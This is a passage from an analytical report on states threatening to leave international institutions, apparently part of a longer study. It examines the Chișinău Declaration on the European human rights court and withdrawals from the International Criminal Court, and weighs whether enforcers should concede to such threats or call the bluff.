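Other governments also complained about the court. In May 2025 Italy and Denmark led nine states in an open letter objecting that the court's case law put "too many limits" on states' freedom to decide whom to expel, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court*. Britain did not sign the letter. Ministers from all the member states met in Strasbourg on 10 December to discuss the matter, and 27 states, including Britain, issued a joint statement.

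In Article 8 cases involving foreign criminals, the 27 wanted courts to give more weight to the seriousness of the crime and less to the person's social, cultural and family ties. They also wanted to confine "inhuman and degrading treatment" under Article 3 to the most serious issues, so that it would not block proportionate decisions to expel people.

On 15 May 2026, all 46 governments adopted a milder text by consensus at a meeting in Moldova's capital. In the Council of Europe's *Déclaration de Chişinău* (2026), they affirm that the ban in Article 3 is absolute. They also say that the threshold for inhuman or degrading treatment should remain high and constant, that courts should avoid needless constraints on expulsion, and that a difference in the quality of health care between two countries should bar an expulsion only in very exceptional circumstances.

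The governments leave the balancing under Article 8 mainly to national authorities, who may decide how much weight to give the seriousness of a crime. The Strasbourg court should have strong reasons before substituting its own view. But national authorities must use the criteria in the court's case law, and the Declaration does not require them to give family ties less weight, which the 27 had wanted. The governments also note that some states are considering "return hubs" in other countries for people with no right to stay, and they reaffirm their unconditional duty to obey final judgments.

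Britain's government claimed more for the Chișinău Declaration than the text supports. The government promised a "more modern interpretation" that would help courts stop serious criminals from avoiding deportation, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The Declaration is political and does not bind the judges. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, finds that it mostly selects restrictive passages from existing case law without challenging earlier judgments. He thinks the court might respond with a subtle rebalancing, and deeper change might need a binding protocol to the Convention. He expects an early test when the court rules on states that pushed migrants back after hostile neighbours had sent them to the border.

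### Concession or reform

Exit threats plausibly produced the Chișinău Declaration. Thym saw a "real risk of withdrawal", above all by Britain after its next election, and argues that the whole system might eventually be destroyed if the court stands still. Britain played a key part in the drafting. *The Chișinău Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*, from BIICL, a British institute of international law, places that role in the context of domestic calls to leave. The governments wrote that a failure to deal with migration could weaken public confidence in the Convention, but the Declaration's paragraphs on migration do not mention withdrawal.

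The stronger evidence suggests that many members wanted the reform. Italy and Denmark started it without threatening to leave, more than half the members signed the December statement, and governments had been making similar complaints for years. Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration* traces these complaints to a reform process that ran from 2010 to 2019. As part of that process, Britain chaired a 2012 conference in Brighton, which led to a protocol that added the primary role of national authorities to the Convention's preamble.

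The British threat probably added urgency and gave reluctant governments a reason to join the consensus. It was unusual leverage, because the government doing the negotiating wanted to stay. Labour could ask for help against the parties that wanted to leave, but it could not promise that those parties would drop their policy in return. They did not drop it, and six months after the Declaration the Conservatives were requiring their candidates to commit to leaving.

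Critics of the Declaration ask whether governments are trading away rights to appease populists, as does *From Chişinău to Makerfield* (Public Law for Everyone, 2026). The Declaration has so far failed to satisfy Badenoch and Farage, if that was its aim. It may instead have been meant to persuade voters that the Convention can change without Britain leaving, and the next election will be a better test of that.

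### Money and example

Russia and Britain threatened the European human rights system with different losses. Russia could withhold its budget contribution, a known sum, and deprive its own people of access to the European Court of Human Rights. Other members could replace the money, and largely did so after 2022, but they could not replace the court for Russians. Few governments would have taken Russia's departure as an example to follow.

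If Britain left, most of the enforcers' loss from exit (d in the bargaining model) would come from the example it set. British courts would still protect many of the same rights, though less securely. But the exit of a founding member that usually obeys judgments would show that a democracy could leave, and politicians elsewhere who dislike the court could point to it. The same fear of imitation arose when African governments discussed leaving the International Criminal Court.

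The concessions enforcers can sensibly offer depend on why a threat to leave worries them. Russia wanted its seats back, and the Assembly could restore them in a week and see the payments resume. In Britain's case, the other governments feared imitation, which a special exemption for Britain would have encouraged. They therefore looked for changes that would apply to everyone. Such changes are easier to defend in principle, but they can weaken protection in 46 countries, including many whose governments never threatened to leave.

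## African and other states against the International Criminal Court

In 2013 African countries were 34 of the 122 members of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and everyone the court had charged was African. When Kenya asked for relief from two trials that autumn, the other members had to consider how many governments might follow if Kenya left the court.

The court opened in The Hague in 2002. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression when national courts are unable or unwilling to. It can generally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one, although the UN Security Council can also refer cases to it.

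### A court without police

The ICC has no police force, so its prosecutor needs governments to arrest suspects, admit investigators and hand over phone and bank records. Article 86 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires members to cooperate fully. If a member refuses, the judges can make a formal finding and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where every member has a seat, but Article 87 sets no penalty (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). A government that dislikes a case can therefore withhold cooperation without leaving the treaty, much as Iran has done with nuclear inspectors.

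A state that wants to leave must notify the UN Secretary-General in writing under Article 127. Its exit takes effect one year after he receives the notice, four times the waiting period under the NPT. The state must still pay any outstanding dues and meet the obligations it acquired as a member. It must also keep cooperating with investigations and proceedings that began before its exit took effect, and the court may continue to consider any matter already before it by then. The one-year wait is meant to stop states from leaving as soon as a prosecution begins, according to the German-language site AFRICA live's *Nach Niger treten nun auch Mali und Burkina Faso aus*.

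In the bargaining model, these terms weaken an exit threat because the case against the state's leaders continues after the state leaves. The state therefore gains less by leaving, and the court loses less. The court still loses jurisdiction over later crimes in that country, unless the Security Council refers them. It may also lose the state's cooperation, even if the treaty requires it.

The court's prosecutor and judges are also poor targets for a threat, because they have to decide on law and evidence and cannot offer to drop a case in return for continued membership. A government that wants a concession must go to the Security Council, which can postpone a case, or to the Assembly, which writes the court's rules, and Kenya tried both.

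### Kenya's campaign for a deferral

After Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007, more than 1,100 people died in ethnic violence and hundreds of thousands fled their homes. Parliament failed to set up a special tribunal, and some members who opposed one said they preferred trials in The Hague. The ICC's prosecutor then began an investigation on his own initiative, with the judges' permission.

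In January 2012 the judges confirmed charges of crimes against humanity against four Kenyans, including two leading politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto. Prosecutors alleged that the two had helped organise the violence on opposite sides. Both faced charges of murder, forcible transfer and persecution, and Kenyatta also faced a charge of rape. They formed an alliance and in March 2013 won election as president and deputy president, so the prosecution now needed evidence from a government led by two of its defendants.

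Ruto's trial began on 10 September 2013, days after Kenya's National Assembly passed its motion to leave the court. On 21 September gunmen from the Islamist group al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi shopping centre and killed 67 people. Kenya could now argue that it needed its president and deputy president at home.

The African Union, to which almost every African state belongs, took up Kenya's case. There was talk of a mass withdrawal before its leaders met in Addis Ababa that October, but they did not call for one. They decided instead that no international court should begin or continue a case against a serving African head of state or government, and said that Kenyatta should not appear in The Hague until the Security Council had answered their request for a deferral.

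Article 16 of the Rome Statute lets the UN Security Council suspend an investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time. On 15 November 2013, seven of the Council's fifteen members voted to suspend the Kenyan cases. The other eight, including the United States, Britain and France, abstained, so the resolution fell two votes short of the nine it needed. Several abstaining members said the Assembly of States Parties was the right place to deal with Kenya's concerns.

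Article 63 of the Statute says that the accused "shall be present" at trial, and in October 2013 the court's appeals judges ruled that a defendant could stay away only in exceptional circumstances. On 27 November the Assembly adopted new rules. Defendants who had come to court voluntarily under a summons could ask to take part by video link, and those with "extraordinary public duties at the highest national level" could ask to let their lawyers attend for them. Judges would decide whether to grant these requests. In January 2014 they excused Ruto from most of his trial. Kenya also wanted immunity for serving leaders, which would have required amending the Statute, but did not get it.

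The exit threat was probably a major cause of the new rules, which members adopted within three months of the Kenyan motion and which closely fitted Kenya's two defendants. It was not the only cause. In June 2013, before the motion, the trial judges had agreed to let Ruto miss most hearings, though the appeals judges then overruled them. The shopping centre attack also made the request look more reasonable. The concession gave up little, because it removed the part of enforcement that Kenya's leaders minded most while both prosecutions continued.

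### Why the Kenyan cases collapsed

The prosecution had begun to lose evidence before the Assembly met. In March 2013 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, dropped the charges against one of Kenyatta's co-defendants after a crucial witness changed his story. That December she told the judges that she no longer had enough evidence to try Kenyatta, because one witness would not testify and another had admitted lying. She spent the next year trying to get financial and telephone records from Kenya's government. In December 2014 the judges refused to wait any longer, and she withdrew the charges. Almost two years after the withdrawal, the judges found that Kenya had failed to cooperate and referred the country to the Assembly.

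Two of the three trial judges ended the case against Ruto in April 2016. Several witnesses had withdrawn or recanted, and in February the appeals judges had barred the prosecution from relying on their earlier recorded statements. In November 2013, after the trial began, the Assembly had adopted a rule that might have allowed the statements, but the Statute forbids applying an amendment retroactively to a defendant's disadvantage. One of the two judges in the majority said he would have declared a mistrial because of witness interference and political meddling. The decision was not an acquittal, and prosecutors may bring the charges again if they find new evidence.

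Kenya's leaders got most of what they wanted by controlling the evidence, which did not require leaving the court or even threatening to. Witnesses had reason to fear testifying against the country's two most powerful men, and the government controlled many of the records. The prosecution also made mistakes, such as building much of its case on witnesses whose accounts it had not checked well enough. The exit threat may have helped a little, since members who feared a mass African withdrawal were reluctant to punish Kenya over missing records.

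### Three notices in 2016

The walkout that members feared in 2013 seemed to begin in late 2016. South Africa gave notice of withdrawal on 19 October, Burundi on 27 October and Gambia on 10 November.

South Africa's dispute with the ICC was over Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, whom the ICC wanted for genocide in Darfur. He attended an African Union summit in Johannesburg in June 2015, and the government let him fly home although a South African court had ordered it to keep him in the country. The government argued that its duty to arrest him conflicted with its duty to respect the immunity of visiting heads of state, and that this conflict hampered its work as a peacemaker.

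In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the notice was unconstitutional. Parliament had approved South Africa's membership, so the government needed its approval before giving notice of leaving. The government revoked the notice on 7 March. It could still try again through parliament, where the governing party had a majority, but it never completed the attempt. In 2023 President Cyril Ramaphosa said that his party wanted to leave, and his office corrected him the same day. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, by then also wanted by the court, stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg that August.

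Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election three weeks after his government gave notice that it would leave the court. His successor, Adama Barrow, revoked the notice in February 2017. The lawyer William Schabas had pointed out in *Part 13 Final Clauses* that the Rome Statute does not say whether a state may do this. The Vienna Convention's general rule, which applies where a treaty is silent, lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, and the UN accepted the revocations by both Gambia and South Africa.

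No independent court ruling or change of government stopped Burundi's withdrawal, which took effect on 27 October 2017. The prosecutor had been examining killings and torture there since April 2016, after the president's decision to seek a third term led to protests and a crackdown. In September 2017 she secretly asked the judges to authorise a full investigation, and they did so two days before Burundi left. They held that Burundi would have to cooperate for as long as the investigation lasted, but the authorities have not cooperated in any useful way. *A Not So Clean Break* (Ochoa, 2026) describes continued killings, disappearances and torture after the withdrawal, with almost complete impunity.

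In January 2017 the African Union adopted a "withdrawal strategy", but Nigeria and Senegal were among the members that objected. Burundi remains the only African country to have completed its withdrawal. This suggests the Assembly overestimated the danger of withdrawals in 2013, although the concessions to Kenya may have helped reduce it.

### The Philippines and the arrest of Duterte

In February 2018 the prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, the stage before an investigation, of killings in Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". Duterte gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the country left on 17 March 2019. The prosecutor asked to open a full investigation only in 2021, two years after the exit. The judges had approved the Burundi investigation just before that country's withdrawal took effect, so the Philippine case raised the harder question of whether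 they could authorize an investigation after a state had left.

Duterte's lawyers relied on Article 12, which lets the court exercise jurisdiction if the state concerned is a party to the Statute. They argued that the state must still be a member when the judges authorise an investigation. They said Article 127 protected only proceedings that had already reached that stage, and that a preliminary examination was too informal to count. They added that the one-year wait gave the prosecutor enough time.

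In July 2023 the Appeals Chamber let the investigation resume by three votes to two, without deciding the effect of the Philippines' withdrawal. The majority said the Philippines had not properly raised the issue in the lower chamber. The Appeals Chamber decided it in April 2026, when it rejected Duterte's appeal by a majority. The judges distinguished between having jurisdiction, which comes with membership, and exercising it, which needs a further step. They read Articles 12 and 127 together and held that a preliminary examination could be a matter "already under consideration". Since the prosecutor had publicly opened hers before the Philippines left, the court could still act on crimes committed while the country was a member. Otherwise, they reasoned, a government could escape the court by giving notice of withdrawal as soon as a prosecutor took an interest in it.

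Nicholas Kaufman, Duterte's lead lawyer, objected that the ruling would let an investigation begin "even twenty years down the line", GMA News reported. The judges thought they had set a limit, because the prosecutor must start an examination before the exit takes effect. But Kaufman's objection has some merit, because the ruling sets no firm deadline for finishing that examination.

Ochoa concludes that the decision stops states from using Article 127 against the prosecutor. That seems right legally, but Duterte's transfer to The Hague depended on domestic politics rather than the law. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, said in April 2024 that he would neither hand Duterte over nor recognise the court's warrants, and he repeated in November that the Philippines would not cooperate, according to Outlook India's *Philippines Ex President Duterte Denies Murder Charges As ICC Trial Opens*.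 Then the alliance between the two families broke down. Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila airport on 11 March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague the same night. Marcos cited his country's commitments to Interpol.

Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026. He pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity, which include 84 murders and two attempted murders, according to CBS News' *Philippines ex-President Rodrigo Duterte goes on trial for the alleged mass killing*. Prosecutors say these are a sample of as many as 30,000 killings, while Philippine law enforcement agencies acknowledge 6,252. A verdict is unlikely before 2028. The court has also issued a warrant for Ronald dela Rosa, Duterte's former police chief. Philippine authorities have promised to hand him over, but he went into hiding, according to Associated Press' *ICC trial for ex-Philippine President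 Duterte to start in November* (2026).

The obligations that survived withdrawal therefore kept the case open for six years, until a government found it convenient to honour them. A leader who takes his country out of the ICC can't be sure that the next government won't do the same. The obligations that survived Russia's departure from the European human rights system have achieved less so far.

### Hungary changes its mind

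Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced in April 2025 that his country would leave the court. He was hosting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted over alleged war crimes in Gaza. With Netanyahu present, Orbán said the court had become "a political tool", the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported.

Leaving could not make Netanyahu's visit lawful, because Hungary was still a full member and had not yet given notice. It gave notice on 2 June 2025, and the following month the judges found that Hungary had broken its duty to arrest him and referred it to the Assembly. Orbán had not asked for any concession, so the announcement looks more like a gesture to Israel and the Trump administration, which opposed the court, than an attempt to bargain.

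Orbán lost the April 2026 election. His successor, Péter Magyar, promised before taking office to stop the withdrawal and carry out the court's warrants, including the one for Netanyahu. In late May, days before the exit was due to take effect on 2 June, parliament repealed the withdrawal law by 133 votes to 37 with five abstentions, according to the Greek news site Newsit. The government also revoked its notice of withdrawal. If the notice period had been three months, as it is under the NPT, Hungary would have left in September 2025, and Magyar would have had to apply to rejoin.

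### The Sahel governments and the American campaign

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, three West African countries under military rule, announced their withdrawal together in September 2025 and called the court an instrument of "neocolonial repression". They sent formal notices only in June 2026, so they will remain members until June 2027. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) points out that the notices do not mention the growing condemnation of mass killings by the three countries' forces.

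The court has investigated Mali since 2013, at the request of an earlier Malian government, and has convicted two men, both members of a jihadist group that had occupied the north of the country. The court is not publicly investigating Burkina Faso or Niger, according to Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso/Mali/Niger*. Under the reasoning of the Duterte judgment, the prosecutor's office could preserve the court's jurisdiction over past crimes in those two countries by opening preliminary examinations before June 2027. The three governments' main gain from leaving is probably freedom from prosecution for what their forces do after they leave.

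Their withdrawal began before the United States started urging others to leave. In July 2026 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to "dismantle the threat" that he said the court posed to American sovereignty, and promised to press its members to withdraw. The United States, which has never joined the court, objects to its investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan and its warrants for Israeli leaders. According to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026), a State Department official said the department would call on countries that "enjoy the benefits of the U.S. security umbrella".

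Chad gave notice of withdrawal from the court on 27 July, four days after an American official telephoned to ask it to reconsider its membership. Its foreign minister mentioned the call publicly. Venezuela and Naoero, the Pacific island state formerly called Nauru, also gave notice. Tajikistan became the fourth country to do so since the American diplomatic push began, as Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* reported in November. In October eight governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, rejected new American sanctions on the court and reaffirmed their support for it, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Trump ellen fordultak a G7 országok* (2026).

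Here outside pressure discourages states from staying in the court rather than from leaving it. Leaving becomes more attractive to a government that has no dispute with the court, and the court has nothing to offer that government to stay. Four of the 125 members gave notice of withdrawal in about four months, which is a small response to American pressure, and two of the four already had disputes with the court. If all seven current withdrawals go through, the court will have 118 members, 29 of them African, unless others join.

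### Selective prosecution or a personal shield

To support the complaint of selective prosecution, Chad stated in its notice that nine of the court's 13 investigations concerned African countries, as did the cases of six of its seven detainees in May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* reproduces the notice.

The figures are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali asked for the court's involvement, and Côte d'Ivoire accepted its jurisdiction before joining. The Security Council referred Darfur and Libya to the court. In Africa, the prosecutor acted without a request from either the government or the Council only in Kenya and Burundi. Since 2023 the court has also issued warrants for Putin and Netanyahu, so it no longer pursues only leaders from weak states.

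But the complaint is partly justified. Three permanent members of the UN Security Council, the United States, Russia and China, have never joined the court, yet they can help send other countries' leaders there and veto referrals of their own leaders or their allies'. Kenya's government could reasonably resent that. Some African governments asked the court to investigate in their own countries, but that doesn't fully answer the complaint, because several of them used the court against their domestic enemies, and the prosecutor charged few officials on the government's side.

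Critics reply that leaders raise this complaint to protect themselves. In Quell's report, Mel O'Brien, an international lawyer, says that the Sahel's rulers want to avoid accountability for harming their own people. Comparing each withdrawal notice with the court's earlier action gives a rough test of her argument.

| State | Notice | What the court had done | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
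| South Africa | October 2016 | Questioned its failure to arrest Bashir | Revoked, March 2017 |
| Burundi | October 2016 | Begun examining a government crackdown | Left, October 2017 |
| Gambia | November 2016 | No public case | Revoked, February 2017 |
| Philippines | March 2018 | Begun examining Duterte's drug war | Left, March 2019 |
| Hungary | June 2025 | Sought Netanyahu's arrest | Revoked, 2026 |
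| Niger, Burkina Faso | June 2026 | No public investigation | Exit due June 2027 |
| Mali | June 2026 | Convicted two jihadists | Exit due June 2027 |
| Venezuela | July 2026 | Investigated its security forces | Exit due July 2027 |
| Chad | July 2026 | No public investigation | Exit due July 2027 |
| Tajikistan | November 2026 | Found that it had failed to arrest Putin | Exit due November 2027 |

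The wish to protect their own officials explains Burundi's and the Philippines' withdrawals well. It explains Venezuela's less well, because American forces had captured its former president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and its government was in American-backed talks with the opposition when it gave notice. South Africa, Hungary and Tajikistan had all failed to arrest a visiting foreign leader, so they were protecting a relationship with another country more than their own officials, though this is uncertain for Tajikistan. Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* notes that neither the UN's record of the notice nor the official reactions to it establish the dispute over Putin as the motive.

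Kenya never gave notice of withdrawal, but its campaign supports the reply that leaders were protecting themselves more clearly than most of the exits do. Prosecutors accused Ruto's co-defendant, the radio presenter Joshua Sang, of using his programme to help organise attacks. Sang was also African and had the same grounds for complaining of bias. But the African Union demanded immunity for serving leaders, and the exemption from attending trial for people with high public duties did not cover him. He had to keep attending while Ruto was mostly free to stay in Kenya.

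## Giving way or calling the bluff: what the cases show

Enforcers call a state's bluff when they go ahead despite its threat to leave, although the state may turn out to have meant it. The table lists these cases alongside those in which enforcers gave way. It also includes the American notice of withdrawal from the postal union for comparison, though nobody was enforcing anything against the United States.

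| Case | Pressure | Form of threat | Enforcers' response | Did the state leave? | Did it later comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993–94 | Special inspection of two sites | Notice, later suspended | IAEA went ahead; United States made concessions | Not then | Froze plutonium production; never opened the sites |
| North Korea, 2002–03 | Oil cut off; IAEA demand to cooperate | Exit declared on one day's notice | No concession | Yes, though its status is disputed | No |
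| Iran, 2020 | European dispute procedure | Foreign minister's conditional threat | Delayed | No | No |
| Iran, 2025 | Return of UN sanctions | Lawmakers' calls and a planned bill | Went ahead after a conditional offer failed | No | No |
| Iran, 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | Bill in parliament | Went ahead | Not by early December 2026 | No |
| Russia, 2019 | Loss of votes in the Council of Europe's Assembly | Threat to leave, with dues withheld | Restored the votes | Expelled in 2022 | Paid its dues; defied major judgments |
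| United Kingdom, 2025–26 | Human rights rulings on deportation | Opposition parties' pledges | Agreed a mild declaration | No | Usually obeys judgments |
| Kenya, 2013 | Trials of two leaders | Parliament's motion; talk of a mass African exit | Refused a deferral; relaxed attendance rules | No | No |
| South Africa, 2016 | Questions over its failure to arrest Bashir | Notice | No concession | No; revoked after a national court ruling | Not clearly tested |
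| Burundi, 2016 | Examination of killings | Notice | Opened a full investigation | Yes, in 2017 | No |
| Philippines, 2018 | Examination of the drug war | Notice | Later sought a full investigation | Yes, in 2019 | Next government handed over Duterte |
| Hungary, 2025 | Duty to arrest Netanyahu | Notice | Found it in breach | No; new government revoked | New government promised to |
| United States, 2018 | None; it wanted new postal rates | Notice | Changed the rates | No | Not applicable |

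When enforcers gave way, no state left soon afterwards. North Korea stayed in the NPT for almost ten more years, but Russia stayed in the Council of Europe for less than three. Of the seven states or governments in the table that won no concession (counting Iran twice), three left.

The two responses are much more alike in their effect on compliance. No government is known to have threatened to leave and then done everything the enforcers originally asked. The Philippines and Hungary changed course only under new leaders. Neither response will probably make the threatening government comply, so enforcers are mostly choosing which loss to risk.

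### How often states carry out their threats

These are well-known cases, so they can't show how often a typical threat ends in exit. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a policy brief by the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), draws on a database they built mainly from news reports and checked against archives and other sources. It covers 534 organisations and contains 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were voluntary withdrawals, or between three and four a year, and the rest were suspensions. According to their article for Good Authority, a political science website, the withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 of the organisations. They found no rise in withdrawals in recent years.

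The brief also says that "by some calculations" states do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw. In Khan's December 2025 interview, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, Vabulas put the figure at 80 per cent. She added that a state still in its waiting period has only threatened to leave. On that definition, a threat can range from a minister's passing remark to a formal notice of withdrawal.

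A formal notice of withdrawal deserves more weight than a remark about leaving. Seven notices in the cases above and in Gambia's are no longer pending. Burundi and the Philippines left on schedule, and North Korea said in 2003 that it was completing the exit it had suspended ten years before. Counting North Korea, states carried out three of the seven, compared with perhaps one or two in ten threats of every kind. The sample is tiny, and these notices are well known partly because they caused trouble.

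In *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi counted more than 120 threats to leave and more than 50 exits across 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. Even if every exit had followed one of those threats, nearly 60 per cent of the threats would have gone unfulfilled. The share is higher if some states left without threatening first. These counts are consistent with the estimates of 80 and 90 per cent but don't confirm them.

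### Why 90 per cent is not the share of bluffs

A state may drop its threat because it never meant it, or because it got what it wanted. The 90 per cent of threats that go unfulfilled include both kinds. The American threat to leave the postal union counts as unfulfilled, and so does President Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that after the NATO threat other members moved faster towards spending 2 per cent of their national income on defence. NATO members had already agreed to that target in 2014, so the threat was probably not the only cause.

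A made-up example shows how far the figure can mislead. Suppose enforcers face 100 threats. They give way to 40, and none of those states leaves. They go ahead against the other 60, and ten leave, or about 17 per cent. On the record, only ten of the 100 threats led to an exit. But the enforcers probably gave way to the threats that looked most serious. If half of those 40 states would otherwise have left, 30 of the 100 threats were genuine. In the earlier bargaining example, enforcers should give way once the chance of exit passes 0.2, so they would go ahead if they estimated it at 10 per cent and give way if they estimated it at 30.

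Other omissions push the figure in different directions. Some politicians threaten to leave only to please voters, and counting them makes threats in general look emptier than those a government makes when it faces enforcement. But enforcers may never open a case against a state they expect to leave, so the most effective threats may never need to be made.

The whaling commission allows a fairer comparison, because it faced similar threats twice. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, several members threatened to leave over quotas in 1959. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan withdrew their threats. The Netherlands left anyway and came back in 1962 after further reforms. In 1982 the commission agreed to a moratorium on whaling. Canada left that year, Iceland in 1992 and Japan in 2018, after many failed attempts to negotiate. At least some of the later threats were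 clearly not bluffs, and concessions probably explain why fewer states left the first time. But a moratorium restricts a whaling country much more than a quota does, so the commission's response was not the only difference between the two cases.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas published an article in 2023 on when withdrawal threats achieve reform, and in a later brief they call the conditions "quite nuanced". *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* cites their work on threats and says that many threats probably extract real changes, particularly when strong states make them. That fits the postal union better than Kenya, which got only a change in the rules on attending trial. But counting the reforms that follow threats can overstate their effect. The postal union had planned to raise some rates anyway, and a simple count would credit the whole change to the United States.

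### Declining states, strong enforcement and arms control

The two scholars find that states are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of other members and when their power is declining. A declining state expects to bargain from a weaker position later, so it has more reason than a rising state to force the issue now. In Huikuri's work on investment treaties, by contrast, lawsuits mattered more once the weaker partner had caught up. The studies measure different kinds of power in different kinds of agreement, so both may be right.

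Neither measure fits the NPT well. A state's closeness to a bomb matters most there, and a country can grow poorer while its stock of plutonium grows. North Korea was in that position in 1993. It had lost its Soviet patron and had reason to bargain quickly, but it also had more to bargain with each time it unloaded its reactor.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that strong enforcement does not make exit more likely. They tested this in several ways and found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) disagree, arguing in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* that authority has always affected decisions to withdraw. As von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise their explanation, the public may punish its government, particularly in a democracy, after the government has given up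 sovereignty to an organisation.

A comparison between organisations can miss what happens when one of them uses its powers against a particular member, so the first finding, even if right, would not be enough for the IAEA to decide whether to demand an inspection next month. An organisation can have strong powers and seldom use them, and governments that expect trouble may avoid joining strict organisations in the first place. Burundi and the Philippines both gave notice of withdrawal after the International Criminal Court's prosecutor began examining them. Vabulas herself said in the interview that states that withdraw are often trying to escape accountability.

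The database also covers very few arms control treaties. Good Authority explains that the database leaves out treaties without a permanent secretariat, such as New START. It also omits the American exits from the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The NPT seems to be excluded too, because it has no secretariat of its own and relies on the IAEA.

The known harm from leaving is mostly to a state's reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, find that when a state leaves an organization, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other governments sign fewer treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the Security Council. A government that thinks it needs nuclear weapons to survive would probably accept those losses. The finding that most threats come to nothing does fit the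 NPT, where Iranian politicians have made many threats and only North Korea has left, but the finding on enforcement is a much less reliable guide to that treaty.

### The case for giving way

A limited concession can do less harm than a state's exit, which can end an inspection system in a day after it took years to build. While the state stays, inspectors or judges can keep working, the government may change, and the dispute is less likely to lead to war.

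North Korea's plutonium freeze is the best evidence for this argument, and Russians' extra years of access to the Strasbourg court also support it. The evidence on escalation is less direct, because when war with North Korea seemed possible by June 1994, the danger came more from the plutonium and the planned sanctions than from the notice of withdrawal.

Delay helped the enforcers much less with Iran than with North Korea, which stopped its reactors in return for what it got. Iran stopped nothing in 2020. The Europeans kept the legal power to use snapback, but by the time they used it, Iran's programme was more advanced and the IAEA knew less about it. Delay is worthwhile if the dangerous activity stops in the meantime. If the activity continues, the state also gains from the delay, perhaps more than the enforcers do.

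A state may also have a fair complaint. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, published in The Loop, reports that founding treaties are more likely to include veto rights or exit clauses when the founding members are very unequal in power. This suggests that weaker states want some protection against stronger ones, including the option to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews in which all members can raise grievances, so that organisations don't have to answer each demand as it comes. Such a review could help with Kenya's complaint that powerful countries escape the court, but it wouldn't help when a government simply wants to keep inspectors away from a hidden waste store.

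### The case for calling the bluff

If a threat to leave can stop enforcement, the members most willing to threaten escape rules that still bind those who obey. Other members may copy them. Even if none do, the enforcers may give up powers they will need later.

The cases offer little evidence that states copy one another. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one state's exit does not usually prompt others, unless the state leaving is powerful. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries followed within five years. Those countries copied an exit, however, and the concern here is whether states copy threats. South Africa and Burundi gave notice that they would leave the International Criminal Court three years after Kenya won its concession, but each had its own dispute with the court, and there is no evidence that Kenya's success encouraged them.

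Concessions may have more effect on the state that receives them. North Korea used the wording it had won in 1993 to justify leaving on a day's notice in 2003. Russia had defied the Strasbourg court long before it got its votes back and continued to do so afterwards, so the concession at most failed to improve its conduct.

The erosion of powers is easier to see. The Assembly lost a penalty it might want to use against other members, and the IAEA never got its special inspection in North Korea. These losses would have mattered even if no other government had noticed.

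Enforcers may also overestimate how much an exit would damage their organisation. In their study of organisational survival from 1815 to 2014, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one member's departure does not generally raise the risk of collapse, though the risk rises when a larger share of members leaves. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found in a series of case studies that regional organisations often became stronger in response to threats and exits. These findings are less reassuring for an inspectorate than for a trade bloc, because the IAEA survived North Korea's exit but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

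Calling the bluff also tests the threat, in line with the bargaining model. When the Europeans called Iran's bluff in 2025, they learned that its threat was weak, but Iran retaliated by cutting cooperation with the IAEA. Even enforcers who are sure that a state will stay in the treaty have to consider how else it might retaliate.

### What separates the outcomes

How much a government would lose by leaving a treaty seems to affect whether it leaves. Membership of the International Criminal Court brings a government few material benefits, so the leaders of Burundi and the Philippines gave up little when they left. Iran would risk its supply of Russian reactor fuel and some diplomatic support by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But outsiders judge these losses partly by what states do, which can make the explanation circular. They may infer that Iran had a lot to lose from the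 fact that it stayed, and then use that to explain why it stayed.

The two attempts at snapback showed that unity among enforcers affects whether they can apply a penalty at all. But the table contains no case in which all the great powers jointly imposed a heavy penalty on a state threatening to leave the NPT, so it can't show whether such a penalty would work.

It also helps if the enforcers can take a concession back. The consortium could stop North Korea's oil, and did so in 2002. Restoring Russia's votes involved permanently changing the Assembly's rules, which was a worse bargain even though the other governments later expelled Russia quickly.

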